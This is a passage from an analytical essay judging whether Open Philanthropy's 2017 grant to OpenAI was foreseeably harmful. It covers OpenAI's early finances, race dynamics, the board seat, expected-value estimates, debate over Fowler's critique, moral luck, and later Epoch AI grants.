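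The accusation combines five predictions: that OpenAI would become a leading laboratory, that its presence would intensify a race, that its nonprofit would lose control, that the board seat would give little lasting influence, and that the grant would make a difference. Judging them one at a time protects a reviewer from being swayed by a good story. If each had a 50% chance, given that the ones before it came true, the chance of all five would be about 3%. In Baruch Fischhoff's experiments, knowing an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. The same effect here would raise the chance of all five to 13%, though each individual estimate would rise only from 50% to 67%.

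A grant could still do harm if some of these predictions turned out to be wrong. For example, OpenAI might have raced even if the nonprofit had kept full control.

### OpenAI's prospects

OpenAI had well-known founders, some of the best researchers in the field, and announced pledges of $1 billion. Open Philanthropy had concluded that OpenAI was likely to matter a lot. But anyone who asked for its accounts would have seen that it was small. Its tax return for 2016 lists 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, later put DeepMind's operating expenses for the same year at around $250 million, excluding its computers.

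In private, Musk doubted that OpenAI could compete. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at his company Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and he was concerned OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. Two years later he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." He may have exaggerated, since by then he had left its board and was building up AI at Tesla, but in 2016 he was still its co-chair and largest backer. If he doubted OpenAI with all he knew, a reviewer can't blame an outsider for thinking it would probably not succeed.

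The best evidence on expert opinion comes from a survey of 352 machine learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Answers to a closely related question, about the automation of every occupation, put the 50% date more than 70 years later, so the exact dates deserve little weight. Grace and colleagues did not publish until May 2017, but Open Philanthropy had funded AI Impacts, the project where Grace worked, and could have asked for the results early.

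The survey supports Open Philanthropy's view that transformative AI might come within 20 years, and it undermines the defence that any race was too remote to worry about. But it included no question about which laboratory would lead.

It was also unclear in 2017 which kind of research would succeed. In February 2016 OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that OpenAI was "doing pretty badly with language right now", and that talented people mattered more than huge computer clusters. By June 2017 Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. That month, three months after the grant, researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later. When the transformer paper came out, OpenAI's updates to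 Musk were mostly about the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand.

Sutskever's forecasts from July 2017 show how well an expert inside the laboratory could predict progress. He expected convincing chatbots within three years, and ChatGPT came out a little over five years later. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and OpenAI to solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool an AI) by the end of August, but neither happened. A funder that had asked him in March would have heard a mix of good and bad predictions, and could not have known which to believe.

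### OpenAI's effect on a race

OpenAI's founders wanted to compete with Google from the start. In May 2015, before OpenAI had a name, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2016 Musk urged Sutskever and Brockman to give the company "a high sense of urgency", and warned that OpenAI would get "whipped by Deepmind" if it didn't hire the best people.

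Those messages were private, but Open Philanthropy did not need them. OpenAI had said publicly that it wanted to keep AI out of the hands of a few, and it was hiring from the companies it was worried about. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers "massive counteroffers", and OpenAI promptly raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 a year. *Wired* reported on the bidding for OpenAI's researchers in April 2016, so anybody following the field could have seen that OpenAI was making other laboratories compete harder, at least for staff.

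Competition for staff does not by itself amount to a race to release dangerous systems. Google was already spending heavily on AI, and Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was about 4% of DeepMind's operating expenses. OpenAI also presented itself as a neutral group that would share its work, and some people with no stake in OpenAI thought the race was happening with or without it. The evidence available in 2017 made it plausible that a successful OpenAI would put pressure on its rivals, but did not show how much of that pressure they would have felt anyway.

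OpenAI acknowledged the danger in its charter of April 2018, a year after the grant. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work). Open Philanthropy could not have relied on this promise when it made the grant, but the charter shows that people at OpenAI took the risk of a late race seriously while Karnofsky was on the board. It is only weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff would have told a donor in early 2017.

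### Control by the nonprofit

In March 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no for-profit arm. A nonprofit can own a business, as the Mozilla Foundation had since 2005, so a donor could have known that OpenAI could create one. A donor who asked might also have learned that its leaders were open to making money. In May 2016 Greg Brockman told Musk he planned to tell Google's policy staff that there was nothing wrong with making money from AI and that OpenAI "may even generate revenue ourselves one day". If he was ready to tell Google this, he would presumably have told a major donor.

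Musk's doubts were better hidden. In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, he had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. He also wrote, in the same message about DeepMind to his Neuralink colleagues, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". Open Philanthropy could have asked him, but someone publicly raising money for a nonprofit has a good reason not to share such doubts with a donor.

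It matters a lot when OpenAI's leaders realised how much money they needed. OpenAI (2024) dates this to "early 2017", which might be before the grant. If the realisation did come before the grant, Karnofsky could have learned from his housemates that OpenAI would soon need billions of dollars, and he could have guessed that donors would not provide them. However, the emails OpenAI cites are from June and July. Sutskever wrote on 12 June that a competitive laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times more computing power than before. A month later he thought that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, and on 13 July Brockman reported that he, Sutskever and Musk all thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right form. OpenAI published its timeline to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, and it did not need dates accurate to within three months to show that.

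OpenAI repeats in *The truth Elon left out* that everyone agreed in 2017 on a for-profit structure as the next phase. Judging by the emails alone, they agreed after the grant. Brockman's private notes from September 2017, in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, were also written after the grant. A reviewer may use them to judge Brockman, but not what Open Philanthropy should have known in March.

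The nonprofit's control has weakened since then, though it hasn't disappeared. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes how Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and how the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a social purpose against profit, in 2025. The nonprofit's board still has a committee that oversees safety across all of OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Open Philanthropy could not have predicted this arrangement, but it could have predicted that a laboratory trying to keep up with Google might need more money than donors would give, and asked what would happen to the nonprofit then.

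### The board seat

The weakness of the board seat was the easiest part to foresee, because it followed from facts Open Philanthropy knew. The funder would pay for three years and get one seat. Altman originally planned for three founders to sit on the board and choose two outsiders by majority vote, and by March 2019 Karnofsky was one of eight directors. He could ask questions and try to persuade people, but he could not block anything alone. His other source of influence was the $10 million a year, which would matter less if OpenAI found richer backers.

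Musk, who had more experience of boards than most people, told OpenAI's founders in September 2017 that there was "basically never a real hardcore battle where an individual board vote is pivotal". The attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 was an exception, and the directors who voted for it lost. Karnofsky had given up his seat two years earlier because of his wife's role at Anthropic. In 2017 nobody could have known that she would help to found a rival, but Open Philanthropy knew the couple were engaged and could have foreseen that a personal conflict of interest might force him to leave. As in *Hughes*, one could predict the kind of trouble without predicting how it would arise.

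The seat did bring information and perhaps some influence. On 22 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky had been "irked" by the move towards a for-profit structure and had possibly offered much more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything. This account is third-hand, and Altman was negotiating at the time. If it is accurate, Karnofsky knew of the plan within six months of the grant and tried to stop it. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another year and a half, but the founders' quarrel with Musk is enough to explain that.

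Dustin Moskovitz later wrote on a public forum that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to prove what difference any one director makes. That is true of most boards, so Open Philanthropy could have expected trouble showing whether the board seat had worked.

### What the money and the endorsement changed

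In that discussion, Moskovitz was mainly answering the charge that Open Philanthropy had sped OpenAI up. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at effectively zero, and he was almost certainly right, since OpenAI was over a year old by March 2017. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run out of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its first donors might have given more. He said Altman had been friendly but not desperate, and had told Open Philanthropy that it was welcome to join in and that there would be no hard feelings if it did not. Moskovitz even hoped that taking part had slowed AI down.

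An anonymous participant replied that critics usually imagine a world in which OpenAI has less money or has to accept worse terms, not one without OpenAI. The participant said these critics take OpenAI's willingness to give up a board seat as a sign that it needed the grant. Moskovitz answered that young organisations routinely give seats to their major backers. Both could be right, because if a laboratory loses little by giving up a seat, the seat is also unlikely to give the funder much power.

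Another participant argued that success in AI research depends partly on how many attempts a laboratory can afford. He or she imagined drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with a 1% chance that any ball is a winner, meaning a model impressive enough to attract serious investment. The chance of at least one winner in n draws is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Without the grant, OpenAI's $137 million in early donations would have been $107 million. That would pay for 107 draws, with a 66% chance of success, while $137 million gives a 75% chance. On these invented odds, the grant adds 9 percentage points. If OpenAI could have spent the whole $1 billion its founders had announced, it would almost certainly have succeeded without the grant, which would have added only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

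Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. As a board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had watched it raise money several times. In his experience, investors responded to a good story and a series of small milestones, so a laboratory did not need one spectacular model to get funding. He also pointed out that OpenAI could in theory have asked its original donors for up to $1 billion.

That last argument has not held up well. Musk testified that he gave about $38 million, far less than the $1 billion he first pledged, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Fortune reported that, by OpenAI's count, donors other than Musk gave more than $90 million, so Open Philanthropy provided up to a third of that amount. Open Philanthropy could have discovered much of the shortfall before making its grant. In February 2016 Musk had agreed to contribute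 $20 million a year for three years, with Altman giving $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. A funder that asked would have learned that the planned budget was $35 million a year and that its own money would add 29%.

Events after March 2017 made the grant matter more than anyone could have expected. In August Musk's money manager withheld his usual quarterly gift of $5 million, and in September Musk told the founders he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year could replace half of what Musk had promised. In July Sutskever had wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000, which he thought would cost at most $18 million over the next year. One payment from Open Philanthropy would have covered more than half of that.

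Other emails support Moskovitz. In January 2018 Brockman reported a "very large appetite" for investing in OpenAI among the people he was talking to, and in December of that year Altman expected to have enough money for about two years even with aggressive growth. So OpenAI could probably have replaced the $30 million. The grant was worth about ten months of income at the average rate of OpenAI's early donations. Ten months is a reasonable upper limit on how much the money alone could have sped OpenAI up, unless an early success in those months led to others, and the real figure is probably much lower.

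The effect of the endorsement is harder to quantify. Altman had written in 2015 that Musk's public support would help with recruiting, and in 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". Approval from a leading safety funder may have helped in the same way. But in the same 2018 message, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing recruits "pretty much only" over pay, which suggests that few of the people it wanted were hesitating to join because of safety.

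The endorsement may have mattered more to people who cared about AI risk. In *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that staff with such motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, and that the money had done far less. He did not think the grant was the reason most of them worked at OpenAI. If it accounted for a twentieth of their effect, it brought powerful AI forward by nine days to eight weeks. Greenblatt made his estimate of the staff's effect after ChatGPT's release, and admitted that it was higher than other people's. In 2017 a funder could have seen that its approval might draw people to OpenAI, but it had no way to know how much they would achieve.

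### The expected value of the grant

Rough numbers show how much these uncertainties matter. Suppose that the board seat gave Open Philanthropy a 2% chance of averting a loss of 100 units. The seat is then worth 2. Suppose also that OpenAI had a 30% chance of becoming a leading laboratory and making the race worse, that the grant had a 10% chance of contributing to this if it happened, and that the contribution would do 20 units of harm. The expected cost of acceleration is

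0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6,

and the grant is worth 1.4 overall. With chances of 50% and 30% the cost is 3, and the grant does more harm than good.

| Chance that OpenAI leads and worsens the race | Chance that the grant contributes | Expected cost | Value of the seat | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 30% | 3.0 | 2 | −1.0 |

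All these numbers are invented, but a well-informed person could have defended any row of the table in March 2017. Ben Hoffman thought weeks later that Open Philanthropy's endorsement was probably worth a lot to OpenAI, and some of his readers thought it was worth nothing. People also disagreed about the harm. Karnofsky believed that losing a few early years of safety research would do little harm, and Nick Beckstead had been unsure whether faster progress was bad at all. If the harm is 5 instead of 20, the grant is worth making even in the last row.

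The table also omits a connection between the benefit and the harm. A seat on OpenAI's board is worth much more if OpenAI becomes important, so anyone who raises the chance of that from 30% to 50% should also raise the value of the seat. If the value rises in proportion, it goes from 2 to 3.3, and the net value in the last row changes from −1 to 0.3. The chance of OpenAI's success then cancels out, and the grant does more harm than good only if its chance of contributing to the race is above one in three. The fact that OpenAI turned out to be important therefore does little to justify or condemn the grant. The verdict depends more on how useful the seat was, how much difference the grant made to OpenAI, and how bad that difference was.

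Even in the most favourable row, the expected harm is 0.6, almost a third of the seat's value. On these figures, acceleration was foreseeable because it was likely enough to count in the decision. Hand's formula also applies to steps short of refusal. A condition on the payments that would have halved the risk was worth adding if its burden was below 0.3, whichever row is closest to the truth.

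## Competing verdicts on the OpenAI grant, and what should follow from them

The OpenAI grant looks like a modestly good or modestly bad decision, depending on the assumptions. Stephen Fowler thought the matter was much clearer. In 2024 he argued on LessWrong that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any further part in AI safety decisions. His post started a long argument about the grant and about what should happen to people whose decisions turn out badly.

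### Fowler's argument and Shlegeris's reply

Fowler wrote that it was becoming clear OpenAI was not giving safety enough priority over capabilities research. He considered this the default outcome, since companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power. He also argued that people who suffer no consequences for terrible decisions have no "skin in the game". He concluded that everyone who had helped to recommend the grant should lose their influence, and that outsiders should re-examine those people's other major decisions. He named Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano.

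Some readers objected to the second premise because OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017. Fowler answered that the people who run a nonprofit can still want power. He was warning about organisations that set out to build AGI, because they may one day have an enormous incentive to break their promises and outsiders have few ways to make them keep those promises. His answer is fair and doesn't depend on knowing about ChatGPT.

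But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. One participant mostly agreed with all three but pointed out that trying to influence an organisation can be worthwhile even when it is hard. If OpenAI was going to neglect safety by default, a director with a real chance of changing that was worth more than a director at a laboratory that would have been careful anyway. This participant thought the attempt had probably done more harm than good but had looked like a great idea beforehand.

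The third premise was also disputed. Many of the people who made these decisions believed that AI might kill them and everyone they knew, so they already had a lot at stake. One reader doubted that anybody in 2017 would have acted differently for fear that independent people might band together to exclude them seven years later. Another replied that people worry about their professional reputations all the time. That worry may make people check more carefully, but it does little to correct a sincere belief that turns out to be wrong.

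Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by the partnership, not by helping OpenAI go faster, so showing that OpenAI was bad would not be enough to show that the grant was bad. He summed up Fowler's position as the claim that the grant was so obviously bad when it was made that people should think much less of everyone who made it, and Fowler agreed. Shlegeris accepted that this kind of argument could work, but only if Fowler showed that the grant was extremely obviously bad, and he didn't think Fowler had come close.

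Fowler's reasons were that the board had failed to get rid of Sam Altman, that the grant had let OpenAI present itself as safe, and that, from what he had seen at conferences and on job boards, Open Philanthropy's relationship with OpenAI had led people to work there. All three rely on what happened later. He also noted that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses. That puts its total spending at about $32 million, of which Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered almost a third. Open Philanthropy could not have seen the 2017 accounts in March of that year, but OpenAI's planned budget would have given it a similar picture.

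His best argument was about other uses of the money. By his estimate, $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for roughly a decade. A reviewer can assess this comparison using information from 2017, without deciding whether the grant sped up AI. The argument is weaker if Open Philanthropy had more money than good projects needed, because it could then have funded both.

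Fowler also read one passage of the grant page too harshly, a mistake that hindsight makes easy. He complained that Open Philanthropy had taken seriously the idea that distributing AI widely might be safe. After another participant quoted the passage, he accepted that Open Philanthropy might have been politely playing the idea down.

### Altman's removal as a near success

Shlegeris did not think that Altman's return proved the board seat worthless. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, bettors on prediction markets thought he might well not return. If he had stayed away, Shlegeris argued, Fowler would hardly have called the grant's effect on OpenAI's governance underwhelming. Fowler was not much persuaded, because he thought Open Philanthropy had known far more about OpenAI than the average bettor.

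Altman's dismissal nearly lasted, so it is poor evidence that the board seat was worthless. But it is evidence for the grant only if the grant contributed to it. Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and Open Philanthropy had let its claim to the seat lapse after the first three years. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, voted to dismiss Altman. Her vote was necessary, because the board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, and all four of the others had to agree. If Toner was on the board because of the grant, the grant made the dismissal possible, but it is only a guess that Karnofsky recommended her.

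Ilya Sutskever's vote was just as necessary, and he was at OpenAI before Open Philanthropy gave it anything. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026), Sutskever put together seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. Within days he publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. The attempt to remove Altman came close to succeeding because Sutskever, a co-founder, turned against him, and Sutskever's reversal helped to defeat it.

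The markets also measured the wrong odds for judging a decision made in 2017. They estimated whether Altman would stay away once the board had dismissed him, whereas Open Philanthropy would have had to estimate the chance of getting that far. Suppose that the grant was worth making only if the seat had a 2% chance of averting a disaster, and that a dismissal was the only way it could do so. If half of all dismissals last, and every lasting one averts the disaster, the funder needed to expect the grant to bring about a dismissal 4% of the time. If only a quarter of the lasting ones avert it, the figure is

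0.02 ÷ (0.5 × 0.25) = 16%.

The second assumption may be closer to the truth. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have overseen them. Some observers thought the staff were bluffing.

The events of 2023 show that a few safety-minded directors could matter, but not that anyone had good reason in 2017 to expect such a chance. Reviewers who approve of the grant because Altman's dismissal nearly lasted are judging the decision by its result, and so are those who condemn it because he came back.

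### Working from inside the laboratories

Some critics care less about the $30 million than about the strategy behind it, which people in the field call the "inside game". Its followers try to make AI laboratories safer by joining their staff and boards, and often give up criticising them in public to do so. One participant in the 2024 argument said the strategy had failed in predictable ways and deeply eroded trust in the community's leaders, and that many of those involved should lose their jobs.

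Another asked whether somebody should have predicted the failure if it was predictable. The critic claimed to have done so publicly since 2018, arguing that bad incentives would defeat the strategy and that conflicts of interest would do wider damage. Those predictions came too late for the grant itself, but they could still count against later decisions, such as what Open Philanthropy asked of OpenAI while paying the remaining instalments, or the choice of safety-minded people to keep taking jobs there.

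The strategy can fail through evaporative cooling. The people who worry most about safety leave first, which makes those who remain less cautious on average and gives the next most worried person a reason to go. The departures that led to Anthropic fit this pattern. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* adds that laboratories can use their safety work to look responsible and avoid stricter rules. Anyone who sends talented people to a laboratory also has to weigh what a few of them achieve as safety advisers against what the others do for its products.

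Insiders are also less useful to outsiders if they can't speak freely. Many people learned only in 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreements themselves. Until then, outsiders could have taken former employees' silence as a good sign. When asked about such agreements in 2022, Karnofsky said that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one. He had left the board by then, and a board may never see such contracts, but Open Philanthropy had wanted the seat partly to learn about OpenAI.

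The strategy has defenders too. One participant thought trying it still looked pretty good, even if some decisions were not the best use of resources. Another could not see how anyone would make AI safe without people inside the labs in some form. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what went wrong with effective altruists' involvement in OpenAI, a reader of *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* answered that perhaps nothing had, and that people had handled a difficult situation as well as they could.

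In a discussion on *Agrippa's Shortform*, one participant said that ostracising safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind would be "a huge error". Another agreed that insiders seemed useful but found it hard to imagine what a well-meaning physicist on the Manhattan Project could have done to lower the risk of nuclear war. The comparison is a little unfair to the labs' staff, because a physicist could not make the bomb less dangerous to the people who built it, whereas an AI researcher may be able to make a system easier to control.

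That is a good reason for safety researchers to work at laboratories, but it doesn't follow that a foundation should give a laboratory $30 million. OpenAI already employed people like Christiano before the grant. Defending the grant requires a separate argument, which is that a director can do things an employee can't.

One participant defended the grant on the grounds that $30 million was a reasonable price for a seat on the board of what became the leading AI company, especially since a nonprofit controlled the company. In this view, the real mistake was losing the seat. About half the board came from the AI safety side at the start of 2023, and nobody did a year later.

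Karnofsky could hardly have stayed on OpenAI's board after his wife helped found a rival. Open Philanthropy had little to lose by asking in 2017 for the right to name his successor. But even without that right, someone with close ties to Open Philanthropy joined the board, and she lost her seat after using it to try to remove Altman. Board seats were of little use to safety-minded directors if they could keep them only by never challenging the chief executive.

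### Rewards and punishments for risky decisions

One reader wanted everybody who had promoted working with AI companies to retire, without necessarily blaming them. Another asked whether people should have to retire whenever a decision turns out badly, since this would discourage bets that are likely to fail but worth making. Suppose a grant has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of good and an 80% chance of doing 15 units of harm. Its expected value is 20 − 12 = 8, so a funder should make it. But a director who has to resign after any harmful result will probably refuse. Even a selfless director might refuse if they think they do the job better than their replacement would.

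Joe Collman pointed out that doing nothing is also a bet. When a director turns down this grant, the world loses 8 units on average, but nobody will hold an inquiry into the refusal. So a director who wants to look wise will make safe grants and pass up the risky ones that would have done the most good. Collman thought Open Philanthropy's real failing in recent years had been too few uncertain bets. He was not sure the OpenAI grant was a bad idea when it was made, though he probably would not have made it.

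Forgiving every failure has the opposite effect. If the possible harm in the example is 30 units instead of 15, the expected value is 20 − 24 = −4, and the funder should refuse the grant. But a director who wants admiration will make it if people celebrate the one such grant in five that succeeds and excuse the other four as ambitious attempts. The remedy is to examine successes as strictly as failures, though few people want to.

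Collman suggested that funders should be free to waste money in ways they can't easily justify, and should be punished only for backing something whose expected impact was clearly large and negative. The OpenAI grant is hard to judge by this rule because the possible harm was large and foreseeable, but it was not clear in 2017 that it outweighed the possible good.

Another participant would judge leaders by how they treated their critics. Leaders who got a decision wrong may keep their jobs if they admitted it was a hard call and could see why others disagreed, but may not if they made opponents look stupid or used their influence to keep them from being heard. Open Philanthropy does fairly well on this test. Karnofsky publicly admitted in June 2017 that the grant was risky and he had some concerns, and Open Philanthropy had discussed the grant beforehand with two institutes likely to be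 critical.

This participant also argued that if a leader didn't have to silence anybody, the mistake can't have been very obvious to others. The argument is less convincing when the leader is a funder, because people who hope for its money may keep quiet without being asked. Newcomers may keep quiet too. One participant, who was new to the field at the time, would probably have disapproved of the grant but assumed that the field's respected leaders had good reasons they weren't sharing.

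### Who could review the decision

Another reader wanted an investigation along the lines of a blameless post-mortem before anyone talked about repercussions. Google's engineers write one after a failure such as an outage. They assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, and look for why that information was incomplete or wrong. The practice comes from medicine and aviation, where a hidden mistake can kill people. It might suit the OpenAI grant because the people who made the grant know the most about the decision, and they are more likely to talk if the reviewers are not trying to remove them.

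A critic replied that this works when managers review the mistakes of people who answer to them. Karnofsky answered to nobody in the AI safety field, and Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field that nobody in it could have forced him to cooperate. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna could have ordered a review, because the money was theirs. But Tuna normally shared the final approval of grants, and Moskovitz has defended this grant in public, so they would have been reviewing a decision in which they had a stake.

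Fowler at first wanted "objective" third parties to do it. When a reader asked who they could be, he agreed it would be better to choose people who had predicted the problem at the time. Such people would be hard to intimidate, but some might have predicted problems with nearly everything.

A blameless review also can't settle the dispute over whether Open Philanthropy should have known better, because its reviewers assume from the start that the organization did the right thing with the information it had. They could still find out what Karnofsky did on the board, which one participant thought was crucial to judging the grant. Outsiders may wait a long time to learn this, since in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, Moskovitz was not sure how much he could legally make public.

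### Blame, regret, repair and trust

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams each wrote a 1976 paper called *Moral Luck* about how far luck should affect moral judgment. Nagel used the term for cases in which people judge someone for something that depended largely on factors outside that person's control. The grant's critics and defenders disagree mainly about resultant luck, the part of a result that the decision-maker did not control.

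Nagel described a driver who neglected to have his brakes checked. The driver will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, but if no child appears, he has only a little carelessness to regret, although he did the same thing. Nagel saw the same pattern in politics. Neville Chamberlain's agreement with Hitler at Munich would have betrayed the Czechs in any case, but if Hitler had died soon afterwards, people would not remember it as a moral catastrophe. Nagel found this way of judging hard to reconcile with the equally natural belief that people are to blame only for what they control, though he did not think it was simply a mistake.

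For a grant review, the second belief is the better guide to blame. If Open Philanthropy failed to ask how its endorsement might strengthen OpenAI or put pressure on its rivals, that failure was as serious in March 2017 as it is now. Someone who would have ignored the failure if OpenAI had become unimportant can't fairly call it disgraceful because OpenAI succeeded.

Karnofsky could reasonably regret the grant even if it was a good decision, provided that it did contribute to the harm. Williams illustrated this kind of regret with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called "agent-regret", which no bystander feels. Other people will try to console him, but they would think something was wrong with him if he got over it too easily.

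A duty to repair can also arise without fault. Someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's window should usually offer to pay for it. For a funder, repair might mean paying for work that reduces the danger, or publishing what it learned from the partnership. How much it owes depends on how much it contributed to any harm, which may be very little. The Google researchers who invented the transformer probably did more to bring about ChatGPT, and hardly anybody thinks they owe the world compensation. Open Philanthropy's duty may be stronger than theirs because it knew about the dangers of advanced AI and chose to take a risk on other people's behalf.

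Losing trust in someone is a judgment about how they will act in future. A bad result can lower trust only as evidence of poor judgment, and it is weaker evidence once a reviewer can see how the person reasoned. But trust also depends on things other than past decisions, such as conflicts of interest. A referee should not take charge of a match in which her brother is playing, even if every decision she has made was fair.

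If a grant helped to cause bad results, those results alone can therefore justify regret, and sometimes a duty to repair, but not blame or a loss of trust. Fowler wanted people to lose their influence, which is a matter of trust, so he had to show that their judgment was poor. A single failed grant is weak evidence of poor judgment when the funder expected most of its bets to fail.

Another of Williams's examples bears on how the board seat was lost. His version of the painter Paul Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Tahiti, without being able to know whether he will become a great artist. If he paints badly there, he was wrong to go. If an injury on the journey stops him from painting there, he has also failed, but he never finds out whether he was wrong. Williams was asking whether Gauguin could justify the choice to himself, and accepted that Gauguin's family might have a grievance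 either way.

Karnofsky's departure from the board was partly bad luck, since a conflict of interest cut the experiment short, but it was also partly a failure of the plan itself. Open Philanthropy had expected existing personal relationships to help the two organisations communicate, and a relationship of this kind forced him out. The board's defeat in 2023 was more a failure of the plan than bad luck, because directors who cared about safety had finally used their power and it was not enough.

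### The argument in 2026

Christiano, whom Fowler had wanted to keep away from decisions about AI safety, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 and serves on its Safety and Security Committee. He estimated a 4% chance that a rapid acceleration in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year, and a 15% chance over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

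This is much like Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2017 that if a laboratory matters enough, even a small chance of making it more careful is worth a lot. But Christiano's decision had smaller downsides, because it did not give OpenAI $30 million, and OpenAI no longer needs help to become a leading laboratory. He may still make OpenAI look safer than it is, though he asked people to judge it by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He also thought that the laboratories could not make the risk acceptable by themselves, and that governments would have to coordinate at home and abroad.

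In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. A government is more likely to listen to them than to critics who have never built a powerful AI system, which is some evidence in favour of working from inside. But it is also telling that people this senior were asking the government to help control a race that their own companies were running.

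Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Connor Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have too many ties to AI companies and are too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The essay appeared in November, the month Anthropic went public. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky now works there.

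Connor Williams's complaint about these ties could be right even if the OpenAI grant was a good decision, because a conflict of interest is a reason for caution whatever the results. The usual answer, which Karnofsky gave in 2016, is that a funder who avoids everyone with such ties loses some of its best advice. But a foundation considering a grant to an AI company can ask people who know the company well for advice and leave the decision to somebody who has no friends, family or shares there.

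## The same test applied to other grants

Critics also point to other cases in which work meant to make AI safer may have sped it up. Former staff of Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy supported, founded a company to automate all work. OpenAI used a technique that safety researchers had developed to build ChatGPT. The founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced DeepMind's founders to their first big investor. In each case a reviewer can ask what the money paid for, how it is supposed to have sped AI up, what was on record beforehand, and how foreseeable the harm was. OpenAI was openly trying to build powerful AI when it received its grant, whereas most of the money in these other cases went to people studying AI or trying to make it safer, so their funders had less reason to expect acceleration.

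### Epoch AI's grants

Epoch AI collects data on AI progress, such as how much computing power developers use, and helps people forecast what AI will be able to do. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records the first grant, of $1.96 million. Critics object to two events, in January and April 2025, so it matters which grants came before them. The records conflict on the date of one grant. Epoch AI's *Funders* dates a payment of $4,132,488 to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives February 2025. Open Philanthropy may have promised the money on the earlier date and formally awarded it on the later one, or one of the dates may be wrong.

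| Date in Epoch's list | Amount | Purpose | What the funder could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic. |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" about AI | ChatGPT was a success. |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | Companies were racing to compete with ChatGPT. |
| April 2024 (or February 2025) | $4,132,488 | General support for two years | On the later date, Epoch had just admitted mistakes over its work for OpenAI. |
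| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improving the FrontierMath benchmark | OpenAI owned most of the benchmark's problems. |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | Three staff members were leaving to found Mechanize, which they announced on 17 April. |

These grants add up to $21.8 million, almost three quarters of what OpenAI received.

### The FrontierMath controversy

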